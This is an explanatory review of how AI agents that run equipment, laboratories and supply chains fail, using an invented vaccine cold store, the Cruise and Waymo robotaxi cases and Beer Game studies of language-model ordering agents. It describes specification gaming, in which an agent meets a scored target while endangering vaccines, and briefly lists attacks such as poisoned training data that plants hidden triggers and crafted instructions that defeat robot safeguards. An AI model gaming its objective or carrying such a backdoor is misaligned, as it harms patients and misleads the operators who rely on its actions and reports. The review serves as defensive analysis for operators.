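# AI agents that control equipment and supply chains: how they fail, how trusted hardware can verify their reports, and what must be shown before they act alone

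## What these agents are and what has to be shown before they act

An AI agent is a system that uses a learned model to choose actions and carries them out over many steps. Most agents work on text and software, but a growing number work with physical equipment and goods. They set valves and compressors in a plant, run instruments in a laboratory, or order goods and decide whether to accept delivery. The organisation that runs an agent, called the operator, is responsible for the agent's actions. The operator eventually has to decide whether a person must keep approving each step or the agent may act alone.

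*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) contrasts these agents with the billions of networked devices that companies installed over the past two decades, most of which sense and report. When such a device makes an error, a wrong number appears on a screen and someone has to act on it before anything happens, but an agent acts on the number without waiting for a person.

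### The control loop

Engineers control a physical process with a loop of three parts. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as the air temperature in a cold room, and produces a number called the reading. A controller, usually a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a target value, called the setpoint, and works out a command. The command goes to an actuator, which is any device that changes the physical world when instructed, such as a valve, motor or compressor. The room cools or warms, the sensor produces a new reading, and the loop repeats.

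The rule inside the controller can be very simple. With a setpoint of 5 °C, a controller might start the compressor when the reading rises above 6 °C and stop it when the reading falls below 4 °C. Plants that need smoother control often use a proportional-integral rule, u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt, where u is the command, e is the current difference between reading and setpoint, the integral adds up the past differences, and Kp and Ki are constants that an engineer tunes. Anyone who has the constants and the recent readings can calculate what the controller will do next.

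Both rules regulate the sensor's reading, so they regulate the room's temperature only as far as that reading represents it. If the sensor hangs next to the cold-air outlet, the controller will hold the outlet at 5 °C while a shelf by the door drifts up to 10 °C, and all the readings on the screen will look normal. Controllers had this weakness long before AI, and learned agents have it too.

Supervisory software sits above the loop. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), sorts the equipment into levels using the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators form level 0, and local controllers form level 1. Level 2 holds the screens and programs that staff use to watch one process and change its setpoints. Level 3 covers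 the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the ordinary business network, which is used for planning and ordering.

An operator can add a learned agent at several of these levels. The agent can replace the controller's rule, supply the controller's setpoints from above, or work in the business network, sending orders and instructions to people. The speed of each level determines what form human approval can take. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) says tasks are allocated over minutes to hours, movements are chosen over seconds, and motor commands are issued over milliseconds. A person can approve a purchase order every morning but not a compressor command every few seconds for a year, so approval for an agent at that level has to come beforehand and cover everything the agent might do.

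The Shanghai team acknowledges that ordinary automation already uses feedback. They distinguish physical AI by how well the feedback loop holds up when conditions differ from those the designers anticipated, and they treat this as a matter of degree. Such an agent is hard to approve because much of its value lies in conditions that nobody specified, which are also the hardest to test in advance.

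### Three kinds of agent

A *learned controller* replaces the rule inside the loop. Training determines how it turns readings into commands, instead of an engineer tuning the constants. One training method is reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm tries out commands, often in a simulator of the plant, scores the results (steady output at low energy use scores high, for example), and shifts the controller towards commands that score better. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, put several such agents in direct control of acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It reported that the plant used 10 to 15% less steam and amine, the solvent that absorbs the acid gases, and about 5% less power.

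Those are the vendor's early efficiency figures, released while the detailed evaluation was still running. Yokogawa described its safety method but did not report the number of faults. It trained the agents in a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and then connected them to its existing control system, CENTUM, so that the plant's own safety functions stayed available. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) describes a later version of CENTUM, on sale from 19 November 2026, that includes AI functions as standard.

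A *language-model agent* writes text, including commands for equipment. Its developer gives it a list of tools, each a named function such as "set target temperature" with a blank for the value. The model writes the name and fills in the blank, and an ordinary program passes the command to the equipment. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes the language model GPT-5 in this role. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments in making protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory mixed and incubated the samples and measured their fluorescence, and the data went back to the model for the next round. R&D World reported 36,000 experiments in six months with minimal human intervention, and the paper reports a cost per gram of protein 40% below the best earlier result.

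According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*, such a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. Requiring a person to approve each reaction would cancel most of that advantage. Mistakes also did little harm in this setting, because a bad recipe wastes a little reagent and the next batch can correct it. Success there is therefore weak evidence about equipment on which one wrong command does lasting damage.

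Anthropic is working to make such connections routine with its Model Hardware Standard, a specification that lets agents operate microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms in parallel, in laboratories and in manufacturing (Moyo, 2026, *Anthropic's model allows AI agents to control physical devices*). The standard works with any AI model, but only a handful of companies had access when the research preview opened in August 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard*). Anthropic was still developing the safety evaluations with those first users.

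A *purchasing or logistics agent* may have no actuator at all. It changes the physical world through suppliers, who ship what it orders, and through workers, who unload, stack or discard goods on its instructions. It also learns the results mostly indirectly, from stock records, invoices and delivery notes. Project Vend and Andon Market, two small shops that language models have run, are examples. The Shanghai team identify coordination as the distinctive difficulty in warehousing. Work has to be divided among many machines as demand changes, and the goods on the shelves have to match the records and the delivery promises. A business can automate every movement in the building and still coordinate by hand, and in practice it compensates with accurate records or spare stock. An agent that cuts spare stock to save money therefore depends more heavily on accurate records.

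Some kinds of deployment run further ahead of official advice than others. CISA and its partners typically place machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the uses they list end in a prediction or recommendation that a person then acts on. They advise operators to "limit active control" by AI "without a human in the loop", and say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such settings. Yokogawa had announced the Fadhili agents five weeks before this advice was published.

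"Limit" is weaker than "forbid" and leaves the decision with the operator. Some of the agencies' reasons may also become less compelling as models improve, particularly the concern that language models tend to produce plausible falsehoods. Other reasons depend less on a model's ability. A model can respond too slowly for the process it controls, and changes in the plant can make its training data outdated.

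### An invented cold store

The following example, used throughout, is invented, and its numbers serve only to make the arguments concrete. A regional health service runs a store for vaccines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. A language-model agent has three duties there.

- It sets the cooling, by writing the setpoint that an ordinary controller then holds.
- It reorders stock from suppliers when supplies run low.
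- It accepts or rejects each delivery by writing an acceptance report. A report might state that a batch arrived at 14:10, that the temperature logger in the box recorded between 3 and 6 °C for the whole journey, and that the batch is fit for use.

The health service is the operator. Clinics inject the vaccine on the strength of the acceptance report, without repeating the checks behind it.

Warmth gradually reduces a vaccine's potency, freezing can ruin some vaccines outright, and a nurse usually cannot see either kind of damage by looking at the vial. No one can restore a spoiled batch. *Physical AI* treats this as a general difference from software, since a physical system has no exact and inexpensive reset. Switching the equipment off is also unsafe, because the room then warms up.

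### Three questions about one delivery

Safety is freedom from physical harm, whatever its cause, and security is protection against deliberate attack. A compressor that seizes from wear is a safety failure because it endangers the vaccine, even though nobody attacked it. If a thief copies the delivery records, security is breached but every vial is unharmed. A single event can involve both, as when someone breaches security to cause physical harm by forging a low temperature reading so that the agent turns down the cooling.

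Before the health service lets the agent act alone, it needs answers to three questions:

1. Is the action safe?
2. Did the approved software produce the report?
3. Is the report true of the world?

The question about the software arises because agents change much faster than the equipment they run. Morabito and Tatipamula estimate that models, prompts and tool interfaces last days or weeks, while machines last anywhere from months to decades. The health service might test its agent in March and find in June that a supplier's update or an intruder has replaced it with a different version under the same name. The March tests would not have covered the software now running the store.

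Two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures, help establish which software or text someone is dealing with. A hash is a short number, often 256 bits long, that a public formula computes from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a very different hash, and with a sound formula nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same hash, so a hash can identify one exact version of a program or report. To sign a report, the signer combines its hash with a secret key, a large number that nobody else may learn. Anyone can then check the signature with a matching public key, from which nobody can feasibly work out the secret one. A valid signature shows that a holder of the secret key signed that exact text. It is not evidence that the text is correct, and a thief who copies the key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

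A signature alone does not identify the program that used the key, so an operator can add remote attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a statement of which software is running. Suppose the health service uses both. A box of vaccine arrives, and the agent accepts it, reporting that it stayed between 3 and 6 °C. The signature is valid, and the hash matches the software version that the health service approved. But the driver had taken the temperature logger out of the box and carried it in a cool bag in the cab, while the vaccine sat at 25 °C in the back. The report is false, but an inspection of the software would find no fault, because the agent handled the readings it received correctly.

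In another case, the logger stays in the box and the vaccine travels at 4 °C, but a technician has loaded an untested version of the agent, which happens to write the same sentence. This time the report is true and the clinics can safely use the batch. But the health service has no reason to rely on the next report, because all its tests were on other software.

An agent running the approved software can also report truthfully and still cause harm. Suppose the batch is sound and the paperwork is in order, but the door has been open during unloading and the room has warmed to 7.5 °C. The agent lowers the setpoint to −2 °C to cool the room quickly, and the vials nearest the outlet freeze. All of the agent's reports are accurate, including its record of the setpoint.

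Conversely, if a faulty logger shows 12 °C for a batch that never left the permitted range, the agent will report a spoiled delivery and reject it. The report is false, but the action is safe in the narrow sense that no patient receives a bad vaccine. The clinics may still run short of good stock.

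## Listing the ways an agent that runs machines can fail

In the cold store, an agent froze the vials nearest the outlet even though its software was approved and its readings were accurate. To look for such faults beforehand, an operator can list them by where they start: sensing, judging the situation, the objective, timing, gradual change in the plant, the handover to people, or an attack. This helps because the first sign of a fault usually appears where it starts, sometimes long before the damage.

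Most of the usable evidence comes from robotaxis. There appears to be no well-documented public case from 2026 of a learned agent doing harm in a factory or process plant. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reported that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, but the kinds named in the article are digital, such as deleted files, intrusions and financial transactions. The OECD's *Malfunctioning AI Robots Pose Immediate Safety and Future Employment Risks* (2025) mentions AI-controlled factory robots that malfunctioned during testing, but the summary is machine-written and has too little detail to learn much from.

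The lack of plant cases is weak evidence of safety, because few plants have given learned agents control. *CISA sets AI red lines for OT*, in Industrial News, quotes an industry specialist who describes adoption across industry and critical infrastructure as limited. Robotaxi crashes are also more likely to come to light, because companies must report them to the US government.

### How a fault in one layer does harm in another

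Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, divide a machine run by a learned agent into four layers:

- The physical layer holds the sensors, actuators and power supply.
- The system layer holds the operating software, the drivers and the messaging that carries readings up and commands down.
- The decision layer holds the models that interpret readings, plan and choose actions.
- The data layer holds what reaches the machine from elsewhere, including training data, maps and software updates.

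These layers sort the parts of one machine by function, whereas the Purdue levels sort equipment by its place in the plant.

Feng and colleagues' main observation is that faults rarely stay in the layer where they began. Suppose the only faulty part is a temperature sensor in the cold store, which has aged until it reads 3 °C too high. The controller holds the reading at 5 °C, so the air is actually at 2 °C. The agent expects a long delivery and lowers the setpoint to 4 °C to leave some margin, which would be sensible if the sensor were accurate. The air falls to 1 °C, and vials beside the colder outlet freeze. The supplier may then train the agent's next version on the store's records and spread the error to other stores.

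Testing each part alone would probably miss the problem, because the agent chose reasonably given the number it received. Feng and colleagues add that the physical process can amplify an error before anyone corrects it, and that ordinary wear, heat or an unsteady power supply can produce the same dangerous state as a deliberate attack.

### Sensing

A sensing failure occurs when a reading stops representing the quantity the agent needs to know. The sensor may have aged, or it may be covered or hung in the wrong place. If the agent uses a camera, its model also has to extract the quantity from a picture, and it might read a 3 as an 8 on a delivery label in poor light.

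A failed sensor sometimes gives readings that are too steady. A cold room warms a little whenever the door opens, so a temperature reading that stays flat through a delivery is suspicious. The operator can also look for two sensors whose readings drift apart, or for a reading that does not change after the compressor has run for 40 minutes.

### Judging the situation: the Cruise accident

Sensors can work as designed while the software misinterprets their data. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the state's Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy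 of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the events from the two reports and advised readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

The pedestrian had crossed the Cruise car's lane against the signal and stopped in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. Exponent found that the Cruise car's software had detected, classified and tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her. The tracking became intermittent within a second after that impact, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car struck her at 18.6 mph. The car braked because its software had detected something in the road ahead.

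The collision detector then registered an impact and inferred which part of the car was involved from the object tracks of the preceding moments. But the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidar, the sensors that measure distance with laser pulses. They could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

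Because the software had classified the collision as a side impact, it chose to pull over to the outermost lane and stop there, rather than make the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Less than a tenth of a second after coming to a halt, the car moved off with the pedestrian underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

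The software's damaging error was about the woman's position. Exponent concluded that better recognition of people would not have prevented the dragging, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person.

In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the blocked view belongs to the physical layer, the faulty map to the data layer, and the false detection of a side impact to the decision layer, which sent an ordinary driving command back down to the wheels. Exponent found no failed sensor or computer and no software fault that could have contributed, so a screen showing the health of each component would have given no warning.

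The car had evidence of the mistake. Its left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The anti-lock brakes triggered as the front wheel ran over her, and 3.8 seconds after the impact a wheel lost grip because her body was resisting the car's motion. Koopman notes that the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It stopped earlier because a check on wheel rotation, which used no information about pedestrians, found that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others.

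Operators of other equipment can look for the same kind of contradiction by comparing the agent's account of events with readings from a simple instrument. In the cold store, the agent might record that the door is shut and the room is recovering, while a power meter shows that the compressor has been drawing full power for an hour.

### A repair that may not have worked

An operator that finds a misjudgement still has to show that its correction works, and Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is having difficulty doing so. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could cause cars to pass school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms after first slowing or stopping. The slowing suggests that the software had registered the bus and then wrongly resumed driving.

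Waymo filed a recall on 10 December 2025 and said it had finished the software fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the fix. By mid-November 2026 NHTSA had reached no finding.

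A majority of incidents after the fix does not prove that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total number of incidents is hidden, and a fair comparison would also need the number of times Waymo cars met a stopped school bus before and after the change. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This evidence is also incomplete, because a citation requires someone to record the violation and the period includes the summer holidays. St-Pierre also reports 19 violations from the Austin school system and six from Atlanta's.

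The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* adds that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. An operator that looked for faults only after damage would therefore have had nothing to investigate. The useful measure is how often the original event recurs, as a share of the occasions when it could have.

### Taking real equipment for a simulation

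An agent can also treat real equipment as if it were still a simulation. Developers often train physical agents in simulators, as Yokogawa did for the Fadhili gas plant. Mistakes in a simulator do no damage, and it can be reset in a moment. A learned controller may then repeat commands that the simulated valve could withstand but the real one cannot. This can happen when the simulator differs from the plant, even if the agent has no mistaken belief about its surroundings.

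A language-model agent can also fail because it relies on text that describes its situation, and that text can be wrong. Suppose the health service rehearses its agent on a simulated cold store, then connects the agent to the real one without removing a line in its instructions that calls the store a test. The agent might switch off the compressor to see how the alarm responds, which would be a reasonable experiment in a rehearsal.

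An operator may see the agent refer to a test or simulation in its written reasoning, or take actions that make sense only if someone can undo them. Before connecting the agent to real equipment, the operator can search its instructions for wording left over from testing.

### The objective

Engineers give an agent a target that they can score, and the score always leaves something out. The agent can then satisfy the letter of the target at the expense of its purpose. Feng and colleagues list this failure, called specification gaming, among the typical risks of learned machines.

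Suppose the health service scores its agent on electricity use and deducts points whenever the room exceeds 8 °C. The easiest way to score well is to hold the room at 7.8 °C, which keeps every reading within the permitted range and lowers the electricity bill. Then a slow delivery keeps the door open for ten minutes, and the room reaches 9 °C. A chart of the gap between the temperature and its limit would have shown the gap shrinking for weeks before that day, while the count of breaches was still zero.

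Cruise's pullover manoeuvre also had a reasonable aim, to clear the road after a collision. Koopman suspects that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars for stopping and blocking traffic influenced the design. The industry calls the stopped state that such a car seeks a "minimal risk condition", but the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the least dangerous option. Moving to a quieter spot is usually safer for other traffic, but in this case it was far more dangerous for the person under the car.

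### Timing

A correct command can do harm if it comes too late, and a command can also come too early, before an earlier one has had time to work. Suppose the air in the cold store takes 30 minutes to respond to a new setpoint, and the agent checks it every five minutes. The agent finds the room too warm and lowers the setpoint by 1 °C. At each later check it finds no change and lowers the setpoint again. After six steps the setpoint has dropped from 5 °C to −1 °C, and the first step is only starting to take effect.

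After overcorrecting once, the agent will overcorrect in the other direction. On a chart, the setpoint and the temperature swing up and down, each swing lagging behind the last command. Logging the age of the newest reading with each command also helps, because a network delay can leave the agent acting on a temperature the room no longer has.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the Cruise car had time to avoid the pedestrian. Exponent concluded in its report's summary that the collision may not have been avoidable, even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman, citing a page in the body of the same report, writes that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact completely. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead, and the car was travelling at 18.4 mph, or 8.2 metres per second.

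The car had little time to avoid the collision. The distance it needed to stop was roughly v²/2a, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. With hard braking on a dry road, at about 7.8 metres per second squared, that is 4.3 metres, or 14 feet. The remaining 7 feet or so would have given the software and brakes a little over a quarter of a second to respond. The software sent its braking command about half a second after she entered the lane. Avoiding the collision would have required a very fast response, but earlier braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

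### Drift as the plant changes

A plant changes after an agent has been trained on its behavior. Seals leak, coils collect frost, and a technician replaces a pump with a different type. The specialist quoted by Industrial News says model drift, the growing mismatch between a model and the conditions it works in, can lead to unsafe control actions.

A capable agent can make drift harder to notice. As frost builds up on the cooling coil, the agent in the cold store keeps the room at 5 °C by running the compressor for longer. The temperature chart looks normal until the compressor is running all the time and can't provide any more cooling, and then the first hot afternoon spoils the stock. Operators can detect the drift earlier by tracking the effort needed to hold the temperature, such as compressor hours per day at a given outdoor temperature. If those hours rise month after month while the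 room temperature stays the same, the equipment is wearing out.

Retraining on recent data can hide the problem further, because the agent learns the worn machine's behaviour as normal. *Physical AI* discusses, as a separate problem, how a machine can keep learning in service without masking the decline of its hardware.

### Handing over to people

Many operators rely on a person to take control when the agent fails. That works only if the person has enough time and the right information to act. The Cruise car had no driver and no one supervising it continuously. Contractors in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for their guidance before moving.

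Communication among people also broke down. The remote staff had video and sound of the collision, yet Cruise first rated it as minor and took two hours to raise the rating to major. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. The first company-wide message that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath came at 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the accident.

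People can also fail by trusting the agent too much. The specialist in Industrial News warns that staff may let an AI recommendation override a manual check. An operator can see this in its approval records. A technician who has accepted 400 proposals in a row, each within three seconds, has probably stopped reading them. Slow handovers are harder to find in the records because they are rare, so the operator has to time them in drills, from the first alarm until someone actually has control.

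### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise staff met NHTSA that morning and did not mention it in their spoken account. They tried to show a video of the whole accident, but the part with the dragging did not play. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to a poor internet connection and to an employee who paused the video at the impact and never resumed it.

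Cruise sent NHTSA the full video later that day. It also filed a written report that again omitted the dragging, although the form asked for post-crash details. Ten days after the accident, Cruise filed a second report stating that there were no updates. A paralegal had prepared that report, and Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that anyone else at Cruise had reviewed it. Cruise included the dragging in a report in early November.

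The California Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. Quinn Emanuel thought it more likely that Cruise had played or tried to play the full version, but a forensic examination was inconclusive. Either way, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging to the department at that meeting. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, states that prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the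 agreement within three years.

The car's recordings were accurate, but the people who wrote the account left something out. The same could happen at the health service when a person summarises its agent's logs after a spoiled batch. The service can detect such an omission if someone outside the group that wrote the summary can compare it with the original record.

### Attack

Attackers can cause many of these failures. Feng and colleagues give three illustrative examples. False signals aimed at a sensor can make the machine brake for an obstacle that isn't there. An intruder on the machine's internal network can send a motor a speed command that bypasses the agent. Corrupted training data can plant a behaviour that stays hidden until the machine encounters a particular scene. Crafted instructions can also defeat the safeguards of robots that run on language models.

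The signs differ with the route. A false signal may affect one sensor but not another of a different type, so the operator can check whether the two disagree. An injected command moves a motor without a matching command in the agent's log. A planted behaviour may give no sign until the triggering scene occurs. If unusual commands then appear, the operator can check whether they began after a particular update and recur under one condition, though an accidental flaw in the update could produce the same pattern.

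## Listing the ways an agent that runs a supply chain can fail

An agent that orders goods can make the same mistake as the cold store's agent, which lowered the setpoint six times before the first change had taken effect. In a supply chain, the delay lasts days instead of minutes, and the mistake spreads to other companies because one company's orders are its supplier's demand. Researchers have studied such agents in simulated supply chains, which they can run many times. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put some in charge of real shops.

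### Goods on order

Suppose the health service wants 100 boxes of a vaccine on its shelves and has only 60. A standing order replaces whatever the clinics use, so the agent only has to close the gap of 40. Deliveries take four days. An agent that looks only at the shelves orders 40 boxes on Monday, then finds the same gap on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday and orders 40 more each time. Monday's boxes arrive on Friday and fill the gap, but another 120 are on their way, and some may expire before the clinics can use them.

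A standard formula, the order-up-to rule, avoids this by counting the goods on their way:

order = target stock − (stock on hand − unfilled customer orders + goods on order)

On Tuesday the formula gives 100 − (60 − 0 + 40) = 0, so the agent orders nothing.

People often undercount the goods they have on order. In an experiment that the management scholar John Sterman published in 1989, participants counted only about 34% of these goods, according to *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026).

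### The bullwhip effect

Sterman's participants played the Beer Game, a training exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order from the next company up the chain, and pays for unsold stock and unfilled orders. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The others see just the orders they receive, which already include someone else's overcorrection, and they add their own. A small change in customer demand can therefore cause large swings in the factory's orders. Economists call this amplification the bullwhip effect.

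The usual measure of the bullwhip effect is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. Suppose customers buy 8 and 12 boxes on alternate days. Each day's sales differ from the average of 10 by 2 boxes, so the variance, the average squared difference, is 4. A shop that restocks every second day orders 0 and 20 boxes in turn, so the variance of its orders is 100 and its bullwhip ratio is 100/4 = 25. Because variance squares the differences, the shop's orders swing five times as widely as demand.

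Ordering in batches is one of four business causes researchers have identified, along with forecasting, rationing and price changes. Joo and colleagues recount that Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue removed all four from the game in 2006 and still found the effect, which the pair traced partly to players who did not fully count goods on order.

### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a separate copy of a language model in charge of each company. They ran the 25-week game 30 times with each model. In every run, customers bought 4 units a week for the first four weeks and 8 a week after that. The researchers compared the results with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions.

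The chain run by Qwen-3 4B, a small model, cost an average of 1,585 in the game's currency, 77% less than the student teams' average. The GPT-5 mini chain averaged 3,927, 33% less than the students. But the worst GPT-5 mini run cost 8,644, more than the average student team. The standard deviation was 26% of the average cost for Qwen, 45% for GPT-5 mini and 52% for a third model, Llama 4 Maverick.

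To see where this variation arose, Long and colleagues took one company's order in one week and calculated its variance across the 30 runs. They then divided it by the same variance for the company's customer:

variance across runs of the supplier's order in week t ÷ variance across runs of its customer's order in week t

A ratio above 1 means that run-to-run differences in orders grow further up the supply chain, an effect called the agent bullwhip. This ratio compares the same week across different runs of the game, rather than different weeks within one run as the classic bullwhip ratio does. With Qwen, the retailer's orders hardly differed between runs, but the distributor's and factory's differed widely. The differences also grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes the stock from which the next decision starts. They persisted when customers bought exactly 4 units every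 week, so changes in demand could not explain them.

Long and colleagues tried to reduce the variation by asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer, but the orders still varied widely. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering rule and that asking it more times repeats the same errors, such as neglecting goods on order. Repeated errors can only be part of the explanation, because a model with one consistent error would place the same wrong order in every run. The answers were probably also spread over many quantities, with none clearly the most common, and the supply chain amplified the differences that remained.

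Further training, in which Qwen practised on simulated demand and learned from the results, cut its average cost to 952 and the spread to 13%. Capping spending, without further training, also roughly halved the spread. But when the researchers trained a separate model for each company on that company's costs alone, the chain did worse than with no training. Independent firms may be limited to this kind of training, because they seldom see each other's costs.

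### Ordering ahead of a typhoon

In November 2026, Joo and colleagues tested newer models on a version of the game with a forecast that could turn out wrong. Goods travel from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, then to a wholesaler and a retailer. On day 11, all four agents receive a warning of a 50% chance that a typhoon will close the port from day 17 to day 19. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. The importer's orders take four days to arrive, so only those placed by day 12 can arrive before a closure.

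The warning justifies only a small response. A closure would deprive the importer of three days of supply at 4 units a day, or 12 units, so a 50% chance of closure gives an expected loss of 6 units. Of the simple rules the researchers tried, the best added half the expected loss to the importer's target stock and left all other targets unchanged. Over 1,000 simulated demand sequences, this rule lowered the chain's expected cost by about 1%.

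On average, the warning did not improve the results of any model's supply chain. Each model ran its chain on ten demand sequences. The benchmark is the order-up-to rule, which cost 593 on the same sequences in normal weather.

| Model running the chain | Cost in normal weather | Cost added by the warning | Extra goods ordered, as a multiple of the expected-loss benchmark | Share of goods on order that the agents counted |
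|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 618 | 17 | 0.9 | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 686 | 26 | 1.8 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 852 | 62 | 3.3 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1,051 | 169 | 2.4 | 27% at most |

The extra goods are for the case where the update pointed towards the port. The added cost could be due to chance for the two GPT models, but the Claude chains had higher costs on all ten demand sequences.

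The last column comes from a regression, which estimates how an agent's order changes with its circumstances. The GPT-6.2 Sol retailer ordered 0.25 fewer units when it had one more unit in stock, and 0.20 fewer when it had one more unit on the way. It therefore gave goods on order 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the weight it gave goods in stock. An operator can run the same calculation on an agent's order history before letting it buy alone.

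The Sonnet chain lost the most, although the Opus chain had ordered more extra goods. The Opus chain mainly paid to hold stock it did not need. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler stocked up from the importer, which could not replace the goods while the port was closed. Each agent had instructions to minimise the cost of the whole chain, and its prompt showed where the port was. Most of the retailers and wholesalers still stocked up, although their own deliveries did not pass through the port.

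These results come from one prompt, with the models set to reason only briefly, and more reasoning might improve them. False alarms caused between 44% and 90% of the losses, so a test that includes only real closures would miss those losses.

### When a second run changes the conclusion

In normal weather, orders in all four of these chains swung less than customer demand. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) found that orders swung more than demand with three smaller models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. In its simulation, adapted from a classroom game about factory management, average bullwhip ratios ranged from 7 to 25 at the retailer and from 13 to 179 at the far end of the chain. The agents tended to run down their stock and then reorder in large lots. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39 to 60% of their decisions.

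Part of the contrast comes from the bullwhip ratio, which divides the variance of a company's orders by the variance of demand. Amar's customers bought about 12 units per period, give or take 3, so the variance of demand was at most about 9. A company that alternates between ordering 0 and 24 units then has a ratio of at least 144/9, or 16. In the typhoon game, demand was spread evenly from 0 to 8, with a variance of 6.7, so alternating between 0 and 8 gives a ratio of only 2.4. Bullwhip ratios from games with different demand therefore don't rank models fairly.

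Amar played each game with three fixed sequences of customer demand, with and without a fire that stopped the supplier's production for three periods. She then repeated the games for DeepSeek and Luna. In the second set, the fire appeared to raise the ratio at Luna's factory from 17 to 99, but in the first set it had made almost no difference (64 without the fire and 60 with it). Some of the first set's games without a fire contained technical failures, but Luna's games with the fire had none in either set. Yet in one of those games, the supplier's ratio went from 8 to 134 when the game was repeated with identical demand.

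The second run overturned a conclusion about how one model responds to a fire. Other conclusions held up, including that DeepSeek's orders varied more at every company than those of a textbook order-up-to rule. Three demand sequences are too few to predict how an agent will handle a disruption, and an operator who watched one calm rehearsal would learn very little about this.

When a model returned no usable answer, because it hit a rate limit or used up its allowance on reasoning, the software recorded an order of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first set and made the model's ordering look more erratic than it was. In a real store, the same error would leave a gap in supply that looked deliberate, unless the log distinguished an agent that chose to buy nothing from one that never answered.

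### Agents compared with people

Jiang, Hong and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (April 2026). For each set-up, they ran the Beer Game 32 times, with 20 periods per game, using two DeepSeek and two GPT models. Like people, the agents showed the bullwhip effect and undercounted goods on order, but the researchers describe the agents' orders as much more stable than people's.

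That description depends on whether one compares means or medians. The mean variance of the agents' orders was between 29 and 58, compared with 1,148 and 8,434 in two groups of human players. The medians were much closer, at 12 to 23 for the agents and 20 to 31 for the people. Most of the gap in the means comes from a few people who placed enormous orders. Avoiding such orders is an advantage, but the typical agent's orders were only somewhat steadier than the typical person's.

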